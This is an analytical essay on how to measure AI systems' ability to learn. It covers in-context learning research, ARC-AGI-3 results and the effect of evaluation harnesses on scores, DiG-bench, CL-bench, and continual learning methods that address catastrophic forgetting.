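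In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning systems were conceptually close to his program with a store of past situations. Current models have clearly gone beyond that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. But a high score on a static test doesn't show that a model can adapt like this. *EvaLearn* (2025), which gave earlier models sequences of related problems, found no strong correlation between their scores on static tests and how well they learned.

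Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle. He suggests that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a person starts life with a brain that evolution has organized, while a model starts with random weights. On this view, comparing the number of words a model was trained on with the number a child has heard is unfair to the model, because it leaves out what the child inherited from evolution.

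Sutskever thinks evolution explains only part of the difference. It may well have given people useful knowledge about seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn these subjects reliably from little data, so he concludes that they probably have a better general method of learning. He also says pretraining has no real human analogue. Neither he nor Amodei offers a measurement that would show how much of the difference evolution explains.

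AI companies spend heavily on teaching their models particular programs in advance, and Patel argues that they would have little reason to do so if the models could soon learn on the job as people do. Patel considers the reply that a developer can train a skill once and give it to every copy of the model. Suppose that training a model to use a spreadsheet program takes 1,000 hours of computing, while learning it on the job takes 10 hours. With 10,000 companies using the model, learning on the job would take 100,000 hours in total, so training in advance would take less computing even if the model learned very quickly.

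Patel accepts this for common tools but not for the many small skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. But laboratories prepare their slides differently, and building a new training programme for each small task in each laboratory would not be worthwhile. A human assistant learns from a few corrections. This seems a better reason to care about learning ability than the size of companies' training budgets.

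### Research that a model can do now

Not all research requires much learning. A mathematician can sometimes prove a new theorem by combining known methods, without any new observations. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a finished model can contribute to new knowledge. An experimental scientist depends more on learning during the work, because nobody knows how the thing they are studying behaves until they test it. The premise that research requires learning what nobody yet knows is therefore stronger for experimental work than for problems that a researcher can solve by reasoning from existing knowledge.

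A university that admits a 22-year-old is trying to predict what that person will be able to do after years of training. A model with fixed weights will get no further training, so an examiner can give it research to do now instead of making a prediction.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot by the AI evaluation organization METR, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This result describes people and models working together, but it comes from actual research work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can do AI research and development without people. The early evidence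 is that they cannot yet.

Forecasting is still necessary even with direct tests, because research projects can take months and results on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. A developer can also train a model on popular research tasks, just as it can on mathematics problems. But for a model that already exists, testing it on a sample of real research may be the best substitute for a static score, without separately measuring its ability to learn.

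### Two models that tie at 70%

Suppose two models both score 70% on a test of experimental reasoning, but one trained on ten times as much relevant material. A laboratory then gives each model access to a kind of chemical reactor that nobody has studied. Each model chooses an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next one, while its weights stay fixed. From time to time, an examiner asks it to predict the outcomes of experiments it hasn't run.

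Which model does better depends on what the extra material was. The table shows the percentage of predictions each model gets right in two cases, calculated from the learning-curve formula with invented numbers and a ceiling of 90%.

| Experiments run | Lightly trained model | Heavily trained model, extra material resembled the test | Heavily trained model, extra material covered many kinds of experiment |
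|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 67.9 | 53.6 | 78.8 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 67.9 | 87.5 |

In the first case, most of the extra material consisted of questions like those in the test. Without that material, the heavily trained model might have scored only 55%. Its general reasoning is weaker than the lightly trained model's, so it learns about the reactor at half the rate (0.05 per experiment instead of 0.10). Chollet and Sutskever have this case in mind.

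In the second case, the extra material described thousands of experiments on other systems, including failed ones. The heavily trained model learned from them which variables usually matter and how to tell a real effect from an error caused by a faulty instrument. It starts higher and improves faster, at a rate of 0.15. Chollet himself notes that knowledge makes it easier to acquire skills.

A third possibility is that the extra material affects neither where the models start nor how fast they learn, so they tie again. How efficiently a training process turned data into a test score may have little to do with how efficiently the finished model learns from a few experiments.

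So an examiner who knew that one model had trained on ten times as much material still would not know which model to choose. The lightly trained model would be the better choice only in the first case. Knowing what the material contained would help, but it would be simpler to test both models on the reactor, or on a similar system that was in neither model's training material.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. In an earlier round by Hong and colleagues, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A shortfall like this could reflect weak learning, poor judgement or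 a lack of relevant training, and an overall score is not enough to tell which.

### Which system is the learner?

Models also differ from the students in Sutskever's comparison in who does the learning. The student who practises for 10,000 hours is the same person who has the career, but with a model, the training process does the practising and the fixed-weight model does the work. An examiner could treat the training process, the fixed-weight model, the model together with its notes, or the company that builds its successors as the learner, and each needs a different test.

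A model with fixed weights can learn only from what is in its context window. To test this, an examiner would have to give it an unfamiliar system, such as the reactor, and see how much its predictions or decisions improve within one session. The rules should be new to both the model and its developer, since a developer who knew them could have trained the model on them. This is the right test for someone who will use the model on separate problems, with a new session for each.

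**The model with its notes** can carry what it learns from one session to the next. Testing this requires a sequence of related tasks and a comparison run in which the examiner erases the notes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding version of such a test. The system learns throughout one continuous lifetime, without resets that undo its mistakes or labels marking where one task ends and the next begins. It has to keep old skills, use them to learn new ones, and revise what is out of date.

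Meinert and colleagues also want examiners to state limits on storage and computing. Otherwise a system can appear never to forget by replaying everything it has seen or by keeping a separate model for every task. They know of no published evaluation in which a single system showed all ten properties they consider desirable. This kind of test is more relevant than one limited to a single session for a company that wants an AI system to work on one project for months.

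The training process turns data into weights. To compare two training processes, an examiner would start both from random weights, give them the same data and computing power, and then test the resulting models on tasks that neither developer had seen. This is rarely practical with large models, because one full training run can take months.

A cheaper approach is to start from partly trained models and give them all the same further training. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a large model from scratch, proposes measuring "learning aptitude" in this way:

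score after N units of data = b + k × log₁₀(N ÷ N₀)

Here N₀ is the amount of data at the first measurement, b is the score at that point, and k is the number of points gained each time the amount of data grows tenfold. Suppose one model has b = 50 and k = 5, and another has b = 40 and k = 15. The first model starts 10 points ahead, but it needs 100 times the initial amount of data to reach 60, while the second needs about 22 times.

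The SII and Xinxu AI team also saved 23 versions of its own model during pretraining and compared their rankings before and after a little further training. Among 13 earlier versions, which all received the same further training, the two rankings correlated at 0.80, and the version that had ranked sixth moved to first. Among 10 later versions, the correlation was only 0.44. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the team trained each version only once and used different benchmarks before and after, and the later versions started within about 1.2 points of one another. Even so, the version with the highest score before the further training was not reliably the best after it.

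The developer learns when it builds better models from the same resources. *No Second Run* treats the whole project, including its researchers, AI agents and infrastructure, as the system that improves. The team made two trial runs before the main one. After the same amount of training data, the average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first trial to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Every run started from scratch, without the earlier models' weights. The gains came from changes the project had made to the data and training methods.

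A fair test of a developer would have to measure its successive models on tasks the developer had not used to guide its decisions, with data and computing power held constant. Chollet's distinction between tasks new to the system and tasks new to its developer disappears here, because the developer is part of the system being tested.

The developer is also the learner that matters most for forecasting future models, and existing models increasingly help it learn. On the SII and Xinxu AI project, AI agents searched more than 130 versions of the code to trace faults in training, and a shared record preserved failed attempts and the reasons for them. The team resolved five complicated problems in about a month and says such problems can otherwise take months. A model that is good at this work can help its developer learn faster even though its own weights never change.

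## Learning within a session by models with fixed weights

A model with fixed weights can answer a question differently at the end of a session than at the start, because the text in its context window has grown. The model computes a list of numbers for every token in the window. An operation called *attention* uses the numbers for earlier tokens to compute those for later ones, so an early example can affect everything the model computes after it.

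Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, give a small made-up rule as an example. Suppose the context window contains abc → cba and cab → bac, and the user then asks about bca. A model that answers acb is behaving as if it knew the rule "reverse the string", although nobody stated it. But "swap the first and last letters" also fits both examples. The two rules give the same result for every three-letter string, but reversing abcd gives dcba, while swapping its first and last letters gives dbca. If the user adds the example abcd → dbca, a good learner will swap rather than reverse from then on.

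### What the model might be doing

A model may have learned the rule in training and use the examples only to identify the task. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3, labelled examples such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and then replaced the labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell, so the models must have learned in training which reviews count as positive. The examples mainly indicated the kind of text and the form the answer should take.

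This account does not cover everything larger models do. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, marking positive reviews as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but the largest followed the reversed labels even though these contradicted what they had learned in pretraining.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a more general account in 2021, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. On this view, a model acts as if it had a prior probability for each of many possible tasks and updated it with each example:

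P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

Say a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for reversing and 0.1 for swapping. The three-letter examples are equally likely under both rules, so they don't change the probabilities. The example abcd → dbca is impossible under reversing, so the probability of swapping rises to 1. The inference is implicit because the network need not contain a list of tasks or probabilities.

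Allan Raventós and colleagues ran the best test of this account that I know of in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict one number from several others. Each task had its own hidden coefficients. Networks trained on few tasks made predictions like a Bayesian who assumed those were the only tasks, and did badly on new ones. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, on the order of 10,000, the networks solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any coefficients. (Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a much broader prior. "Non-Bayesian" in the title means that the networks departed from the narrow prior.) The same kind of network can therefore learn either to choose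 among known tasks or to apply a general method, depending on how varied its training is. This fits Amodei's view that broad training teaches a model to generalize.

The general method might resemble *gradient descent*, the procedure that developers use to train networks, in which they repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the hidden rule is y = 3x and the window contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). A learner that models the data as y = wx, starts from w = 0 and takes one step of size 0.2 arrives at

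w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3

and predicts 12 for x = 4. A simplified attention layer can make the same prediction without ever storing w. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, uses the results to weight the earlier values of y, and adds them up:

0.2 × [(4 × 1) × 3 + (4 × 2) × 6] = 12

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand which weights would make such a layer perform one step of gradient descent. They then trained a layer from scratch on regression problems, and its predictions almost exactly matched those of the hand-built one. This shows that training can produce a learning procedure inside fixed weights, at least in a very simple network. It is weaker evidence about language models. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum above, but Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) found that a real language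 model was much more sensitive to their order than gradient descent is.

### Whether this counts as learning

All of those experiments used toy networks or models far weaker than current ones. More recent work has partly shifted from how the mechanism works to what it can achieve. In *Learning without training*, Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google (2025) proved that a transformer block with added context produces exactly the same output as the block without that context but with slightly changed weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and adding examples to the context changes that input from 3 to 4.5. The output rises from 6 to 9, as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had changed from 2 to 3.

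The result is exact, but the equivalent change in weights is different for each question and disappears with the context. For example, if another question gives the layer an input of 5 without the examples and 6 with them, the equivalent weight is 2.4. So, unlike in training, the model has not learned a single new set of weights that it could keep.

Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) concludes that mathematically it is. In experiments designed to separate learning from memorization and from the effects of wording, models improved with examples, but they relied on regularities in the prompt that could mislead them when test items came from a different distribution. Their accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) predicted the behaviour of small transformers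 throughout training by treating them as a mixture of two strategies, one that memorizes the training tasks and one that generalizes beyond them. The older accounts may therefore be more compatible than they seem.

For measuring learning within a session, the mechanism matters less than whether the rules were new to the model. A test must also account for how much evidence the model used to find those rules.

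### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published the first such test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models scored poorly on the test for five years. Then OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public tasks, scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

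ARC Prize suspects that practice produced part of this progress. The foundation's paper on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could have a model invent new tasks in the same style, solve them, check its solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private test tasks would be very different from something the model had practised. The paper's evidence is one line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of numbers, and Gemini correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

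ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target, changes it by touching certain markers, and runs out of energy unless it stops at refuelling stations that each work only once. The first level is easy enough to win by luck, and later levels combine the rules introduced in earlier ones.

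The designers limited the games to the Core Knowledge that Chollet borrowed from Spelke and avoided letters, numbers and recognizable pictures. To keep the games novel, they judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize uses 55 of those, the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

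### Squared action efficiency

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes on first meeting a game. If a human baseline player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system's score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

with a cap of 115%. (The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.) With a human baseline of 10 actions, the scores are:

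| AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring makes trial and error lower the score sharply. In practice, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of actions to save money, so the 100-action run in the last row would stop at 50 actions and score zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. A game's score can't exceed 100%, and the final result is the average over all the games.

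At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces a move to the median player and explains that, under the old rule, one lucky early choice could set a standard that others could not reach. Suppose four people finish a level in 10, 12, 18 and 30 actions. The old baseline is 12. The new one is 18, because with an even number of finishers ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, whereas an ordinary median would be 15. An AI system that takes 18 actions would have scored 44% on that level before the change and scores 100% after it. However, the change raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

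The official baseline is now almost the same as the human median, but it counts only people who finished the level. All ten players finished one public game, but only 2 of 14 finished another, so the baseline for that game's last level comes from two people. The baseline is also a composite, because the median player may differ from level to level. A typical tester would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average was 48% on the public games.

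### Results from March to November 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays from the spring. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. Models also mistook the games for old ones like Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Sometimes they won despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got no further.

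Scores then rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and compress the conversation into a summary when it gets too long.

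| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The result for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two November Standard results in posts from that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it is too far above 79% to be a Standard result. ARC Prize also lists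 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, again without naming the harness.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised the 99.9% score. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in two months. In November, the ranking of the two leading models also depended on the harness, with Fable 5.2 ahead in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead with the adapter.

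GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in a third run, which used the adapter and maximum reasoning effort and scored 98.6%. The model used about half as many actions per level as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

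### What the harness contributes

OpenAI had already found in July that the harness had a large effect on scores. In the official harness then, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest moves. It had to work out the game again each turn from its remaining moves and some brief notes. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long conversations. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they were not developed for the benchmark and any customer can use them, though he noted that they make comparisons between companies less equal.

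The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass the test with it. The adapter seems fairer to me for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A learner who can't do that will look slow however good their inferences are. The Standard score partly measures a narrower ability, deciding which notes will be useful later.

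A harness can also give a model a procedure for learning. In Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness, the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program that predicts the result of each action. The harness replays every earlier move through the program and reports any wrong predictions. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without taking actions in the real game. As the model carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops the plan at the first mismatch so that the model can revise its theory.

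On the public games, this harness raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code, an ordinary programming harness, to 99.2%. To see which parts mattered, the researchers ran the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. It scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% with a version that used theories in prose instead of code, and 52.4% with a version that didn't stop at mismatches. They conclude that leading models could already understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use what they know. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize doesn't accept results on them as evidence of progress towards AGI. It has also seen a harness built at Duke University take Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but leave it at 0% on another.

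### What action efficiency leaves out

Counting a player's actions in a game roughly measures how much experience of that game the player needed. The count doesn't include reasoning, computing power or money. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The count also excludes everything before the first move, so in terms of Chollet's formula, it covers part of a system's experience and none of its priors. Suppose one model has never seen anything like these games, another has practised on 100,000 imitations, and both finish a level in 20 actions. They get the same score, although the first has learned much more during the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this kind of practice domain-specific overfitting and says that official scores should discount it as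 far as possible.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much such practice contributed. Anthropic did not explain why Opus 5 did so much better than earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as plausible reasons. Purpose-built systems can do well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.6%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The winner of the 2025 preview competition, also from Tufa Labs, scored 12.6% on a much smaller set of games. But GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 13.3% to 38.3% involved no training, so practice can't account for that part of the rise in scores.

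The number of actions also depends on both learning and planning. On the fifth level of the game with the carried symbol, a version of Zeng and colleagues' system without the planning tool started with a theory that correctly reproduced all 252 moves so far. It still took 233 actions to finish, while the full system took 65. Most of the extra actions probably came from poor planning rather than a failure to learn the rules, but the score would count both as inefficiency.

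ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it does not say that the model is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and real work is seldom like this. The testers were most impressed by the model's notes, in which it had invented a compact shorthand for object positions, the state of each mechanism and its planned moves. This is nearly the opposite of the failures in the spring, when models saw the effects of their actions but couldn't build a theory from them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, agrees that this is a real advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that the key question is how robust the ability is, and nobody knows yet.

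### Discovery without pictures

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 70 games that makes it easier to separate a player's ability to find rules from its ability to see the screen. The whole world of each game is a short string of characters, often on a single line. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Many of the games include a sandbox for experiments, and extra steps carry no penalty within a generous limit, because the researchers wanted to encourage experiments that don't lead directly to the goal.

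In one game, the player learns on level 2 that the letter n can build a bridge over a barrier. On level 3 the barrier is three characters wide, so the bridge is too short. The player can find out by experimenting in the sandbox that standing on a ~ triples the effect of an action. The player then has to return to the level, carry the ~ to the barrier, stand on it and build the longer bridge.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model tested on all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, it won 69. Almost all of its earlier losses therefore came from failing to discover the rules rather than failing to apply them. This comparison separates learning from performance much more cleanly than ARC-AGI-3 does.

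The comparison with people is less reliable. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt, but the players were volunteers who mostly liked puzzles, and the researchers used them only to check that the games were possible to beat. The results therefore don't show that a typical person would win more than 50 games. On the levels that both people and Gemini finished, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini took 46.

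Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, finished every level of all five. Battleday and colleagues infer that part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 is visual and spatial. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that perception is not what limits leading models, because the Duke harness got a high score through the same interface. The two results are compatible if models can read the grids, but with difficulty, and a good harness does some of that work. The text versions were also only approximate copies, and the public games are the easier ones.

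Newer models have largely caught up on the public part of this benchmark too. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games, three from each level of difficulty. At maximum reasoning effort, it won 19 games with a basic harness and all 21 with the Schema harness. Schema made more difference at medium effort, raising wins from 11 to 19 and cutting lives lost from 96 to 34. In *Import AI 469*, Clark guessed that models would reach human parity on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. That date now looks too late, although the 49 private games are the real test.

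Battleday and colleagues suspect that the best models do well because developers now train them in a vast range of practice environments, so that many new short games fall between ones they have practised. That would be the result of Raventós and colleagues on a far larger scale. Whether this counts as learning ability or stored skill depends partly on definitions, but researchers can test how far the models' success extends with games that are less and less like anything in training.

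### Learning from supplied documents

At work, people more often learn new rules by reading than by experiment. Shihan Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University (2026) tested how well models learn from reading in *CL-bench*, where CL stands for context learning. (Asawa and colleagues' Continual Learning Bench is a different test.) Experts wrote 500 sets of material containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have. They invented it, altered real sources, or used very new or obscure ones. A model might have to apply the rules of an invented game or find a pattern in experimental data. The material contains everything needed to solve the 1,899 tasks.

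Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in February 2026. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, it solved less than 1% of a sample of the tasks, so nearly all of its score was learning gain rather than prior knowledge of the answers. Few other benchmarks include this control. GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably do considerably better if they have improved as much as those in the ARC-AGI-3 table.

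Strict marking also partly explains the low scores. Tasks have an average of about 17 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to solve a task. If it met each criterion independently 90% of the time, it would solve only about 0.9¹⁷, or 17%, of the tasks. The criteria are not actually independent, but a model that scores 17% could still have learned most of what the documents contained.

The DiG-bench rules that Gemini had for its 69 wins were short, and every sentence mattered, so the result doesn't show that models learn easily from whatever they read. The material in *CL-bench* can run to tens of thousands of words, and a model has to find the relevant parts and combine them. Models did worst on the tasks where they had to infer a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the material. Dou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models overlooking or misusing the material,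 and sometimes falling back on what they had learned in pretraining. The small models in Wei's experiment did something similar when they kept to the usual labels even though the examples reversed them.

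## Learning across tasks and over time

What a model learns in one session, such as the rules of a game or how a client labels invoices, helps in later sessions only if the system keeps it. A deployed system can store it in the model's context window, in notes or a database outside the model, or in the model's weights.

### Context, notes and weights

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window. The model can use new information immediately and word for word, and nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. The drawback is that the model has to process more text with each task. If each task adds 10,000 tokens and the model reads the whole history once per task, it reads 8.2 million tokens over 40 tasks, compared with 400,000 if it starts each task afresh. Developers can save and reuse much of this computation, but a million-token window would still be full after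 100 tasks. The model may become less reliable long before that. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that performance can drop sharply depending on how long the text is and where the relevant passage lies.

When the context window fills up, many systems have the model replace the older part with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. This frees space, but the model has to select what to leave out without information about what later tasks will need.

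A system can instead write notes to a file, or use a separate program that extracts facts, stores them in a database and retrieves those that seem most relevant to each new task. Notes last between sessions, and a person can read, correct or delete them. But the system has to write down the right things and find them later. A note that never ranks high enough to be retrieved is as useless as a deleted one, a problem that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. Outdated notes can also do harm.

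If the system changes the model's weights, the model can use what it has learned without rereading or retrieving anything, and the change may help with cases beyond those that produced it. But changing the weights takes computing time, and a mistaken lesson is harder to remove from them than from a file because nobody knows exactly which of the model's billions of numbers hold it. A company that serves thousands of customers with one set of weights would also have to keep separate changes for each customer whose information was private.

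### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can also destroy what it already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small neural network that had learned to add 1 to other digits. When they trained it to add 2, it quickly lost its ability to add 1.

A network with two weights can show why this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 4 for the input (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops when each is 2. Task B requires an output of 6 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero in task B, training on B changes only w₁, which rises to 6. The network gets B right, but its output for A is now 8. Weights of 6 and −2 would have solved both tasks, but the training data for B included no examples from A, so training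 never lowered w₂.

Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem here, and developers often do this with real models. But they must then keep old data and train on it again, and no small sample covers everything a large model can do. Retraining from scratch avoids forgetting but costs much more. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, says that retraining whenever new data arrives is unsustainable, and that adapting an existing model often leads to catastrophic forgetting.

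Another approach is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used a small language model in which one layer contained about a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of adjustable numbers. For each token, the model finds the few slots whose keys match best and combines their values. A new fact therefore involves only a tiny fraction of the slots, but some of those also help with almost everything else the model does. To avoid changing these, Lin and colleagues ranked the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

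score = share of the new text's slot accesses × log[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

The background batches are samples of ordinary training text. If there are 1,000, a slot that receives 2% of the new text's accesses but appears in 999 background batches scores about 0.00002. A slot that receives only 0.5% but appears in 9 background batches scores about 0.023, over a thousand times as much. The method updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes every other weight in the model.

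Lin and colleagues taught the model new facts and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions unrelated to those facts. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of additional weights. With the sparse method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on how a developer updates the weights. However, the experiment used a small model and isolated facts, and learning a job also requires skills and judgement.

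### Continual Learning Bench

None of these methods is useful unless it improves later work. The Continual Learning Bench of Asawa and colleagues, released in June 2026, tests this in six domains. Each domain has a sequence of problems with a common structure that a system can discover only by working through them:

| Task | Length | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in one codebase | 19 issues | How the code is organised |
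| Monitoring a radio band | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 studies | Patterns shared by studies that record data differently |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | Naming and formatting conventions |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The opponent's weaknesses |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 forecasts | How sales grow at each store |

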